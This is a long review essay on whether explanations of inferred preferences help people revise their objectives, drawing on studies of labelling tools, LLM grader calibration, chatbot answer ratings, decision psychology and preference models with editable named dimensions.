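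Eighteen people who tested Mocha in a lab reported understanding the data and the model better. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that they also labelled more efficiently and that the model learned their intentions better. The researchers also say the tool helped people reflect on their own definitions. But Mocha gives people a new case, a display of where the rule fails, and a language model's opinion on the right label, all at the same time. Someone who widens their definition of a sandwich might do so because they saw the grilled cheese, or because the language model had already called it a sandwich.

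New cases can also reveal a preference or help create one. Most people would already have called a grilled cheese a sandwich, so that example only exposes a careless definition of "sandwich". They may have no ready answer about a hot dog, in which case the example makes them form one. Showing that cases cause a revision therefore doesn't show that the person already held the revised view.

Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In *DynamicLabels* (Park, 2024), 16 practitioners refined their label sets after looking at a crowd's labels for the same data. The crowd's labels helped them explore other perspectives and notice conflicts and edge cases they might have missed. The staff member at the food charity who reconsidered the importance of travel time had also been looking at other people's models.

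People may also change their goals because of what a model can't do. In their 2014 review, Amershi and colleagues describe music students who trained a program to turn gestures into sounds. Some students adjusted their goals to match what the program seemed able to learn. They heard the results immediately and needed no explanation to make this change. Similarly, if the flat-hunter gave up on a garden because the website kept failing to find one, their new priorities would reflect the website's limits as much as their own wishes. A professional cellist who trained the same program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed, but nothing in the account suggests that this changed what she wanted.

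### Criteria that form during grading

Companies that build products on language models have to check far more outputs than people can read, so they often have simple programs or other language models do some of the checking. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps make these automatic graders match their users' judgments. A language model first suggests criteria, such as the length or tone of an answer, and the user edits them. A second model writes several possible tests for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match these grades. A report card then shows how closely the chosen tests match the user's grades.

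Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. EvalGen let them grade at least five outputs before choosing any criteria, and those who did still refined their criteria as they graded more and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs.

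Some criteria also seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. Someone grading product descriptions may not think of banning exclamation marks until a model uses four in a row, though they might have agreed with the rule if someone had suggested it earlier.

Criteria drift can make an automatic test look better even when the test stays the same. EvalGen scores a test by its coverage, the share of bad outputs it fails, and by its false failure rate, the share of good outputs it fails. Suppose a user has marked five outputs as bad and 15 as good, and a test fails four of the bad ones and three of the good ones. Its coverage is 80% and its false failure rate is 20%. The user then looks again at the three good outputs that failed and decides that two of them are bad. The test now fails six of seven bad outputs, or 86%, and one of 13 good ones, or 8%. The scores improve by the same amount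 whether the user noticed real faults or started to judge outputs by the test's standard.

The report card comes after the grading, so it can't have caused the drift during grading. The suggested criteria are harder to rule out as a cause. Users who asked for suggestions saw a language model's list before judging anything, and there was no comparison group to show how the list affected them.

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found a similar pattern in 12 people with experience using automatic graders. Each spent 25 minutes refining a language model's scores for patients, essays, products or job candidates. They discovered criteria gradually as they looked at the results, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Another noticed that candidates who scored 8 had a kind of data experience that those who scored 9 or 10 lacked, and wanted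 to know which criteria the model had prioritized, which the scores alone couldn't show.

The researchers then built Attune, which offers such an explanation. A language model compares records in pairs and turns the comparisons into consistent scores. Attune derives criteria and rules from the results, and the user can edit these or move a record to a different score. In one example, a clinician sorts simulated casualties from 1 to 4 by severity. An ordinary scoring prompt gives a 4 to both a child with no pulse and a child who has a pulse and makes eye contact, though clinicians rated the second child a 2. Attune displays its rules, so the clinician can look for the condition that causes such a mistake and change it.

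Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law tested Attune and quickly came to trust the criteria it had derived, which Chopra and colleagues count in the tool's favour. But the criteria came from a language model's comparisons, not the experts' own judgments, and the experts had no other criteria to compare them with. The experts may have trusted the criteria quickly because the criteria were good, or because they had not yet settled on their own and accepted the first reasonable ones they saw. Attune lets users score chosen records themselves and check the model against those scores. Users who did this before reading the criteria would have a record of what they thought beforehand.

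*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) gives writers feedback on their criteria as well as their drafts. The writer works with a rubric, a table of weighted criteria with a description of each level of quality. In one example, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a draft reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so it scores 56 out of 100. If the writer raised the weight of creativity, where the draft reached only level 2, to 40 and set the other weights to 20 each, the same draft would score 52. The writer can ask why the draft got a particular level, why it didn't get a higher one, and how to reach it. iRULER also scores the rubric against a second rubric for judging rubrics, and suggests improvements.

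iRULER produced better work than simpler kinds of feedback in two experiments, one with 48 people revising a text and one with 36 writing a rubric. Participants also found it more helpful and closer to their own judgment. Unlike most of the studies of changing criteria, these experiments had comparison groups, but they measured the quality of the results and how well people thought the tool fitted their judgment. A rubric can improve because its author has described the same standards more clearly or because they have adopted new ones, and you can't tell which from a quality score. Bai and colleagues scored the work with language models and checked the scores against human experts, who could judge the rubric but not whether it was what its author had wanted.

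### Rating the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether experienced judges have steadier standards. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper by other scientists and was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would return. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

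The overall score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change may have been zero. Individual researchers' scores were much less steady than the average, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody gave the same score twice. By the study's calculation, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

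The researchers' priorities stayed much the same. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities counted towards the overall score, and found these weights stable between the two rounds. This evidence fits people who apply steady priorities unevenly, like the nurse in the lens model example, although the study's title refers to drift. The study can't rule out a new priority, though, because the researchers had to use the eight qualities on the form, whereas EvalGen's users could add their own criteria.

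The result still matters for anyone who trains a system on people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. It seemed to choose better ideas, but the gain disappeared once they allowed for the change in the repeated idea's score. If the AI ideas rose from 6.0 to 6.5 while the repeated idea rose from 6.0 to 6.4, for example, most of the apparent improvement would come from more generous scoring. Repeating an idea is a simple way to detect this shift, though a single idea gives only a rough correction when people's scores vary so much.

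### An experiment with four groups

People revise their labels, criteria and scores even when no one explains a model to them. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers would need to compare people who saw the same cases with and without one. They would also need a group that saw a sham explanation, because a believable explanation might prompt revisions whether or not it was true.

The rental website could run this experiment. Every participant would first choose between pairs of flats and say how much ten minutes less commuting is worth to them. The website would then randomly assign them to one of four groups. One group would see nothing new. The other three would see the same 20 additional flats, one group with no explanation, one with the figure from each participant's own choices, and one with a figure from somebody else's choices. The website would then ask everyone for their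 price again. The table gives invented percentages of people who revise their price.

| Group | People who revise | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No further flats | Not assumed | No row above: this group shows how much answers change by themselves |
| Further flats only | 20% | The effect of seeing more flats |
| Further flats and a sham figure | 32% | The effect of seeing a believable figure |
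| Further flats and a true figure | 35% | The effect of the figure being true |

The experiment includes a group that sees no further flats so that the experimenter doesn't mistake ordinary inconsistency for the effect of seeing more flats. The same person can answer the same question differently without having changed their opinion. If this inconsistency followed a bell curve among the Duke researchers, roughly two-thirds of them would differ from their own earlier score by more than a point.

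With these percentages, the true figure raises revisions from 20% to 35%, but the sham figure produces 12 of those 15 percentage points. Only three points depend on the figure having come from the person's own choices, so most of the increase is not evidence that explanations help people discover what they want.

Detecting that last difference would take a very large experiment. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

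n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two revision rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of risk. For rates of 20% and 35%, the numerator is 0.16 + 0.2275 and the denominator is 0.15², or 0.0225, so each group needs about 135 people. For rates of 32% and 35%, the numerator is slightly larger, but the denominator is only 0.03², or 0.0009, so each group needs about 3,900 people.

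An experiment with 135 people in each group could therefore show that the website's figure has an effect without showing whether it matters that the figure is true. The margin of error on the difference between the true and sham groups would be about 11 percentage points either way. Even if the researchers found no clear difference, they couldn't conclude that the two figures work equally well, because the true figure could still work considerably better than the sham one, or somewhat worse.

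Counting revisions also ignores where people end up. Suppose people first said $50, but their choices implied $150. If those shown $150 moved to $120, while similar people shown a sham figure of $300 moved to $220, the revision rates could be identical even though the figures had moved people to different prices. Comparing the final prices would show this, and with far fewer participants. If the average prices in the two groups differed by 0.3 standard deviations, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect it. The sham figures would have to differ clearly from people's own, though, since somebody else's choices might also imply $150.

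Every group that saw the 20 flats would have to see the same ones, because the selection matters. In earlier work with CueFlik that Amershi and colleagues review, people who saw only the images that best and worst matched a concept trained significantly better models than people who saw all the images in ranked order. The number of flats matters too. Some people teaching a robot that constantly asked questions said they would "lose track of what they were teaching". The groups should also spend about the same time on the task, since people with an extra figure to consider may revise only because they thought for longer.

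Each participant who changed their price should also say why. Someone in the sham group who writes "this isn't me, I care about the light" is correcting the model, and shouldn't be counted as having changed their objective. Reasons given afterwards are not fully reliable, as the choice blindness experiments showed, so asking again a week later would help. By then the researchers should have told the sham group that their figure was false. If they kept their new price anyway, they might have found their own reasons for it, or the false figure might still be influencing them.

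None of the studies of labelling, grading and scoring described here had all four groups. The baseball experiments by Balzer and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback, but all of it was true, and the students weren't deciding what they wanted. The EluciDebug experiment had a group without explanations, but it assigned everyone a target. In Mocha, EvalGen and Attune, people could work out for themselves what they wanted, but the explanations came with new cases or a language model's suggestions.

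Until someone runs such an experiment, a revision that follows an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation caused it. The rental website could easily gather some evidence by hiding the figure from a randomly chosen half of its users while showing everyone the same flats. If both halves changed their prices equally, the more likely cause would be seeing the flats alone, and there would be little reason to show the $150 figure.

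## Which should count when stated priorities and choices disagree?

Even if the rental website ran the experiment with four groups and found that its true figure had caused people to lower their price, that wouldn't show that the new price was better. The flat-hunter would have guessed that ten minutes were worth $50 but chose as if they were worth $150. Anyone who wants to help has to decide which of the two values to act on.

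Explanations often produce this conflict because they put a person's choices next to their stated priorities. How much the two disagree depends partly on how researchers measure them.

### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held up to seven conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people, 21 models and 29,347 answers.

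To find out what people rewarded, Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were stand-ins for the qualities in the survey. The stand-in for safety, for example, was the number of phrases that urge caution. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length.

Length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for its other features and the model that wrote it. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety 80.5 out of 100 on average.

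People's stated priorities hardly predicted these weights. People who ranked a quality one standard deviation higher rewarded its stand-in by only 0.09 points more on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

A count of cautious phrases is a poor measure of safety, and participants' own impressions of how safe an answer was hardly followed it. Results based on that count are therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they want from a chatbot. When Chen and colleagues instead measured how strongly other participants had perceived each quality in a model's answers, the average effect of a stated priority rose to 0.93 points. The effect vanished when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, so people weren't just favouring models that were better at everything. Some of the improvement may still come from averaging many people's impressions, which is less noisy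 than measuring a single feature of one text.

Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants. A participant who saw "you reward length" on a display could fairly reply that they had been rewarding what looked like information. They might then take back some of their ratings, because a long answer can be wrong, but their objective would not have changed.

Participants' specific requests predicted how they weighed length in their ratings better than their general priorities did. In comments written after each conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative importance participants gave the seven priorities did not detectably improve this prediction. The estimate is rough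 because the researchers' rules for spotting requests caught only about a fifth of them.

Participants also rated their reasons for preferring the answer they had scored highest. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on the same quality, and were only weakly related to its measured features. But both sets of ratings came from the same questionnaire, so some of the agreement may reflect similar wording or people justifying a choice they had already made.

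Chen and colleagues then tested what information about a person helped a model predict which of two answers that person would score higher. A model with no personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. The table shows how much each addition changed that accuracy.

| What the researchers added | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
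| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A stronger model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, adding written feedback would raise correct predictions from 658 to about 659, and using the stronger model would raise them to 669. Written feedback was the only personal information with a gain clearly above zero, before any correction for testing 12 kinds of information.

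The analysis also found stable differences between people in how much they rewarded length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average weight of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But participants had a median of six conversations, too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and fitted weights to each half, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.02. A chatbot that showed people their personal weights after six conversations would be giving them something close to a sham explanation, even though the weights came from their own ratings.

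More data may help, but two related studies that Chen and colleagues cite are not encouraging. PRISM-X brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on pooled preferences. LiteraryTaste compared 60 readers' stated tastes with the choices each reader made between 100 pairs of texts, and found that the stated tastes were of limited use for modelling the choices.

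All these tests use the ratings as the standard. They can show that stated priorities predict ratings poorly, but someone who wants factual answers and has been rating longer answers higher may prefer a system that ignores those ratings.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists disagreed about this kind of self-knowledge long before chatbots existed. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. In their view, people who are asked for reasons offer a plausible theory, which is right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

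To study self-insight, researchers ask people how much weight they give each piece of information and compare their answers with weights fitted to their decisions. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that fitted weights reproduced people's judgments better than stated ones did. This comparison favours the fitted weights because regression picks the weights that best reproduce the judgments. But when people described their policy as simply weighing and adding, their stated weights gave predictions similar to those from the fitted weights. Chen and colleagues cite work such as *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) for the view that self-insight is real but partial, and that it depends on how researchers measure it.

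Stated priorities and choices can appear to disagree because the questionnaire may not let people describe what they did, or because the statistical model may be unable to represent it. Morris and colleagues think that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's awareness by assuming that everyone weighs each attribute and adds up the results. Their method allowed for shortcuts, and the people choosing homes reported their weights far more accurately than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. About half of those people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving out that half lowered the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People reported their shortcuts less accurately than their weights.

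Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed them all of another person's choices, and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people know something about their choices that they don't learn by watching themselves. The experiment can't show that people's estimates of their own weights are more accurate than a fitted model's, because it measured accuracy against the fitted weights.

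Each home was described by nine attributes, and the questions afterwards named the same nine. PRISM's participants had to apply a word like "factual" to several paragraphs of text, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The flat-hunter's case is closer to the homes study, at least for rent and commuting, so their guess of $50 deserves some weight.

### When giving reasons leads to regret

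Asking people to think about their reasons can backfire as a way to settle a conflict between their stated priorities and their choices. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam had a correlation of 0.11 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons also reduced agreement with expert opinion.

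If you enjoy a jam, you aren't mistaken just because an expert disagrees with you. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues accepted this objection and measured people's own satisfaction. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their choice of degree and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and picked one to take home while no one was watching.

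Eight of the 22 students who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 in the comparison group. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the students to ask whether they had hung the poster, whether they would keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale combining their answers, the students who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others averaged 0.26.

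Wilson and colleagues suggest that the humorous posters were easier to praise in words. Students listed about twice as many reasons for liking them as for disliking them, adopted the opinion their reasons implied, and returned to their usual taste once the poster was on the wall. The effect was greatest among students who had taken few art courses. A display of weights could mislead people in a similar way, since designers choose features they can name and measure, such as rent and minutes, which are easier to defend in an argument than the feeling of a room.

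The poster experiment doesn't fully support this explanation. If students regretted their choice because giving reasons had led them to a worse poster, those who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as satisfied as students in the comparison group who took one. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, against 0.23 in the comparison group. With only 14 and 19 people in these groups, the gap may be chance, but analysing reasons may also make people somewhat less satisfied whatever they choose.

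Critics have also questioned the jam study. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had just given, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most students also tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, though five people are too few to settle the question.

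Later experiments gave mixed results. Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014) describes an experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden in which people who chose a poster immediately were no more satisfied than people who thought it over. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found that justification lowered people's confidence on the trials that required it and changed little else.

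A better-known replication failure concerns a different claim, Ap Dijksterhuis's argument that people make better complex decisions after a few minutes of distraction because unconscious thought weighs the information for them. A replication with 399 people found no such benefit. Jonathan Baron, who edited the journal that published the replication, told Scientific American that if the effect exists, laboratory experiments can't capture it. This is a reason to doubt that people decide better by leaving the decision to their unconscious, but it doesn't show that giving reasons is harmless.

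There is also evidence that reflection helps. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a study by John Hauser and colleagues in which people decided which of 30 realistic products they would consider buying, did a structured exercise about their preferences, and explained their decision rules in an email to a friend. A week later they judged another 30 products. People who had judged the first products or done the exercise before writing the email gave rules that better predicted these later decisions.

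The harm seems most likely when a choice depends on a feeling that is hard to put into words. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* makes this point about the posters, whose only purpose was to please their owner. Wilson and colleagues contrast them with can openers, where people's stated reasons for choosing one are probably their real reasons. Choosing a flat involves both kinds of judgment. Someone can calculate the yearly cost of the commute without seeing the flat, but may need to visit to know whether they would like living there.

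### Why past choices can't settle it

One way to compare the $150 and $50 figures is to check which better predicts the flat-hunter's past choices. Suppose the flat-hunter chose 100 times between a cheaper flat and one that cost $100 more but was ten minutes closer, and took the closer flat 62 times. If the model values ten minutes at $150, it always predicts the closer flat and is right 62 times. If it values ten minutes at $50, it always predicts the cheaper flat and is right 38 times.

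The original weights were bound to do well, because the website had fitted them to these choices. Testing on held-out choices from the same months can detect overfitting, but not a mistake the person kept making. If the flat-hunter says they overvalued short commutes all spring, then by their own account a better objective would disagree with their choices. Counting that disagreement against the flat-hunter assumes the choices were right, which is the point in dispute. In a similar test at the food charity, R2's rule didn't match 12 of 50 answers, and he kept it.

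Nor does it help to assume that the person makes a lot of mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual way of allowing for error, which adds a number, β, for how reliably a person chooses what they prefer. For two options it turns the Bradley–Terry formula into:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

If we assume a lower β, both fitted weights grow by the same factor, so ten minutes are still worth $150. The formula treats mistakes as random noise, but the flat-hunter claims to have erred repeatedly in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that real errors are often systematic in this way.

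Past choices can be evidence for a person's correction to the model. If the flat-hunter says they cared about light, and adding light to the model improves its predictions on held-out choices, they were probably right about their own behaviour. But if someone disowns their past choices and edits the model accordingly, a drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the edit reflects what they want, since a careless edit would lower accuracy too.

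### What else could make an objective better

The choices a person makes after the revision are a fairer test of it. If the flat-hunter settles on $50 and then chooses accordingly for two months, the new price has begun to match their choices. But people often fail to act on priorities they still hold. The flat-hunter may be tired when they open the website and pick the nearest flat, as before. A bad revision can also pass this test if the website sorts its list by the new weights and the person mostly picks from the top.

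Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, used consistency to argue against reflection. In their experiments, people who deliberated on their preferences evaluated the options less consistently than people who didn't. But people can be consistent about a price that has little basis. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe someone who might pay 20p to avoid a particular pain and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later. On one interpretation, people have almost no idea how to convert pain into money but try to be consistent once they have named a price. Similarly, someone who accepted a sham figure of $300 for ten minutes could apply it consistently to every flat in the city.

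Waiting a few weeks would catch a revision that was only a passing mood, as long as the mood had passed by then. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews studies of how people's ratings of things change after they choose between them. In one study, people rated the jobs they had chosen more highly after 15 minutes, but the change had gone after 90 minutes. Requiring a revision to last could also rule out sensible ones, since a new parent may value a short commute far more only until the child starts school, and it could let through a prejudice that lasts a lifetime.

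Endorsement after reflection is the test that best fits Rawls's method, but the poster experiment shows how it can fail. The students who had given reasons rated the poster they went on to choose slightly higher than the other students rated theirs. If asked that afternoon whether their choice reflected their taste, most would presumably have said yes. People may also endorse a conclusion because of how they reached it. *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* cites research in which people thought their spontaneous thoughts revealed more about them than their deliberate ones, so the same preference might seem more authentic to someone who reached it while daydreaming.

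Later satisfaction would have caught the poster mistake, but it can mislead because people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. Psychologists usually explain this as a way of easing doubts about the alternatives they gave up. A tenant who took the wrong flat may be happy there by the autumn. Satisfaction is also a poor test when the objective isn't mainly the person's own pleasure. A food charity, for example, can't judge its priorities by how pleased its staff are with them. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice as a feeling that people might do well to change by examining their reasons. A landlord who did this and accepted a tenant he would once have refused might feel uneasy for months but would still have chosen better.

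The test that deserves the most weight therefore depends on what the objective is for. For the colour of a sofa, later satisfaction matters more than whether the buyer can defend the choice. A rule for dividing donated food needs to treat similar cases alike and withstand other people's objections. When revising their objective, the flat-hunter could say what would prove them wrong, such as still resenting the train in March. A prediction is harder to explain away than satisfaction or regret that someone asks about afterwards.

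### Wants, better-informed wants and standards

All these tests assume some view of what a system owes the person it serves. One view is that it should satisfy the preferences people actually have. This respects their authority over their own lives and stops a company from overruling them because it thinks it knows better. It also gives designers something they can observe. But the flat-hunter's words and choices both express actual preferences, and this view doesn't settle which to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran raise this problem for any account on which people's preferences have several layers. They add that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people or gets its way by shaping what they come to want.

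Another view gives priority to the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. The economist John Harsanyi called these a person's true preferences, as opposed to the manifest preferences seen in their behaviour. This view gives us a reason to prefer a revision based on a correct calculation of a commute's yearly cost to one based on a made-up figure.

But nobody can observe a perfectly informed flat-hunter, so a system has to guess what that person would want, and its designers' opinions can easily influence the guess. There may also be no single answer, because someone who reads about the health effects of long commutes and then about the dangers of debt might settle on a different price from someone who reads the same articles in the opposite order. In practice, designers can only improve the conditions a little, by giving people accurate facts and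 time to think, and then ask them again.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the basic target, whether for one person or for many. In their view, people build preferences out of values and reasons, and a utility loses most of that content. Some values may have no common scale, so a person can't say how much of one would make up for a loss of another. Rational choice theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A fitted weight can represent a preference against renting to foreigners in the same way as a liking for gardens.

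They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a specialised system would follow norms for its task. On this approach, the rental website could act like a good letting agent without first finding the flat-hunter's true price. It could point out that their choices and stated budget disagree, explain the cost, and leave the decision to them.

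A letting agent who meets every agreed standard still needs to know what the client wants. Negotiating the standards also means asking people for their views, which can be influenced in the same ways as any other answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning rewards from people can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing off against another. Weighing rent against travel time may be such a task, but helping someone decide whether to leave their partner is not.

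Their paper also lists ways of representing preferences that a person hasn't settled, such as giving an option a range of utilities instead of a single number. The website could record that saving ten minutes is worth between $50 and $150 to the flat-hunter. If a flat costs $200 more and saves ten minutes, the time saved is worth less than the extra cost anywhere in that range, so the website can rank the flat lower whether the words or the choices were right. If the flat costs only $100 more, the ranking depends on which value is correct. The website could then show both flats with an explanation of why they aren't ranked, though it would still have to put one of them first on the screen.

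## Do objectives edited by their owners make better training targets?

The rental website can record the price of ten minutes as a range, but it needs definite weights to rank flats, just as a company training a chatbot needs them to score answers. If either asks people to check and edit what a model has inferred about them, it has to convert the edits into numbers. It also needs to know whether learning from edits and choices together produces a better objective than learning from choices alone.

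Researchers have tried this with moral dilemmas, films and a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The edits or explanations helped in most cases, but the researchers didn't all define a better objective the same way.

### Finding dimensions that people can recognise

The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues starts from an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers computed from the text describing each option. Similar texts get similar numbers, but no single number has a meaning a person could recognise. A preference model could fit a weight to each number, but 20 choices are far too few to determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could interpret the result.

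To find a few readable dimensions, the researchers gave a language model 100 pairs of options. For each pair, it wrote five reasons someone might choose the first option and five for the second. The researchers asked it for general tastes, such as being drawn to slow-building tension, and not for comments on the particular films. It then merged the 1,000 reasons into recurring themes and condensed those into ten named dimensions. The dimensions for films include humour, emotional depth and historical authenticity, and those for dilemmas include moral integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition.

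The researchers then link each dimension to the embedding. The language model compares options on one dimension at a time, for instance by judging which of two films is funnier. It judges each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep only the judgments that agree. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these into a humour score for every film. A regression then finds the weighted sum of the embedding's 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores. With these weights, called the humour direction, the system can estimate how funny a new film is from its embedding alone.

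Users can edit only the dimensions that come from the language model's reasons. If none of those reasons had mentioned music, someone who picks films for their soundtracks would have no dimension to edit, just as the flat-hunter had no way to tell the website about light. The ten film dimensions account for about 15% of the variation between embeddings. The researchers also built 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, but these account for only 6% and overlap more with one another. AI companies would most want to use the method on chatbot answers, but the researchers didn't test those dimensions on people.

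### How an edit changes the weights

After each choice, users see inferences about three of the dimensions on which the two options differed most. For dilemmas, one might be "You value Tradition Adherence". Users can keep or remove each inference in one version, and in the other they can move it to any of five levels, which for dilemmas range from downplaying a quality to prioritising it.

Each level stands for a number. An inference that the user keeps or moves contributes the number for its level, and a removed one contributes zero. Averaging these numbers for each dimension gives a set of weights, θ̄, based on the edits. The program scales θ̄ up or down until it is as large overall as the weights fitted to the choices alone. It then searches for the final weights, θ, that make this total as small as possible:

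−sum of log P(each recorded choice) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first part is smallest when the weights make the recorded choices most probable, so minimising it alone would give the maximum likelihood fit. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squares, so the second part penalises large weights, which a handful of choices can't justify. The third part penalises weights that are far from θ̄. Statisticians call this a prior because it represents expectations about the weights that don't come from the choices. μ determines how much the edits count compared with the choices, and when it is zero the edits have no effect.

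Suppose the rental website used this method with two dimensions, short commutes and natural light. It has shown the flat-hunter four pairs in which one flat was better by one unit on both dimensions, and the flat-hunter chose the better flat in three of them. To predict this 75% rate, the two weights must add up to 1.10, but any split of that total fits these choices equally well. With a very small λ, the program splits it evenly, at 0.55 each.

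The flat-hunter now removes every inference about commuting and keeps the ones about liking light. This gives the commute a weight of 0 in θ̄ and light a weight of 0.78, which keeps θ̄ the same size as the original pair of weights (0.55² + 0.55² is about 0.78²). The last column shows the weights the program finds with μ at 1.

| | Choices only | Edits only | Choices and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on short commute | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 |
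| Weight on natural light | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Chance of taking a flat that is better on both | 75% | 68% | 73% |
| Chance of taking a bright, distant flat over a dark, near one | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The edits mainly change the website's predictions for a new kind of pair, where it previously could not predict which flat the person would take, and hardly affect those for the kind of pair the flat-hunter has already seen.

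### Twenty choices about dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses publicly in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices. In each experiment, about a third of the participants only made these choices, a third could also keep or remove inferences, and a third could move them between levels.

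For the people who only chose, the researchers compared a model that used the ten named dimensions with one that used ten random directions in the embedding. For the people who also made edits, they compared a model that used choices and edits with one that used the same named dimensions but ignored the edits. They fitted each model to 19 of a person's 20 choices, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice.

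The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The "live" columns use the values of μ and λ used on the website during the experiment. The "tuned" columns use values that the researchers chose after the experiment and tested only on people whose data they hadn't used to choose them.

| What the researchers added | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
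| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Moving inferences between levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

With 20 choices per person, one extra correct prediction is worth five points. The named dimensions added between one and two correct predictions per person, and even the most successful edits added slightly less than one. The loss of 0.7 points on films is too small to distinguish from zero.

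Most of the improvement came from the dimensions, which required no effort from the user. The named dimensions beat random directions and, in a harder test, did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options vary most. A language model has apparently learned enough about why people generally choose things to make up for a shortage of data. A company can benefit from the dimensions even if it doesn't show them to users.

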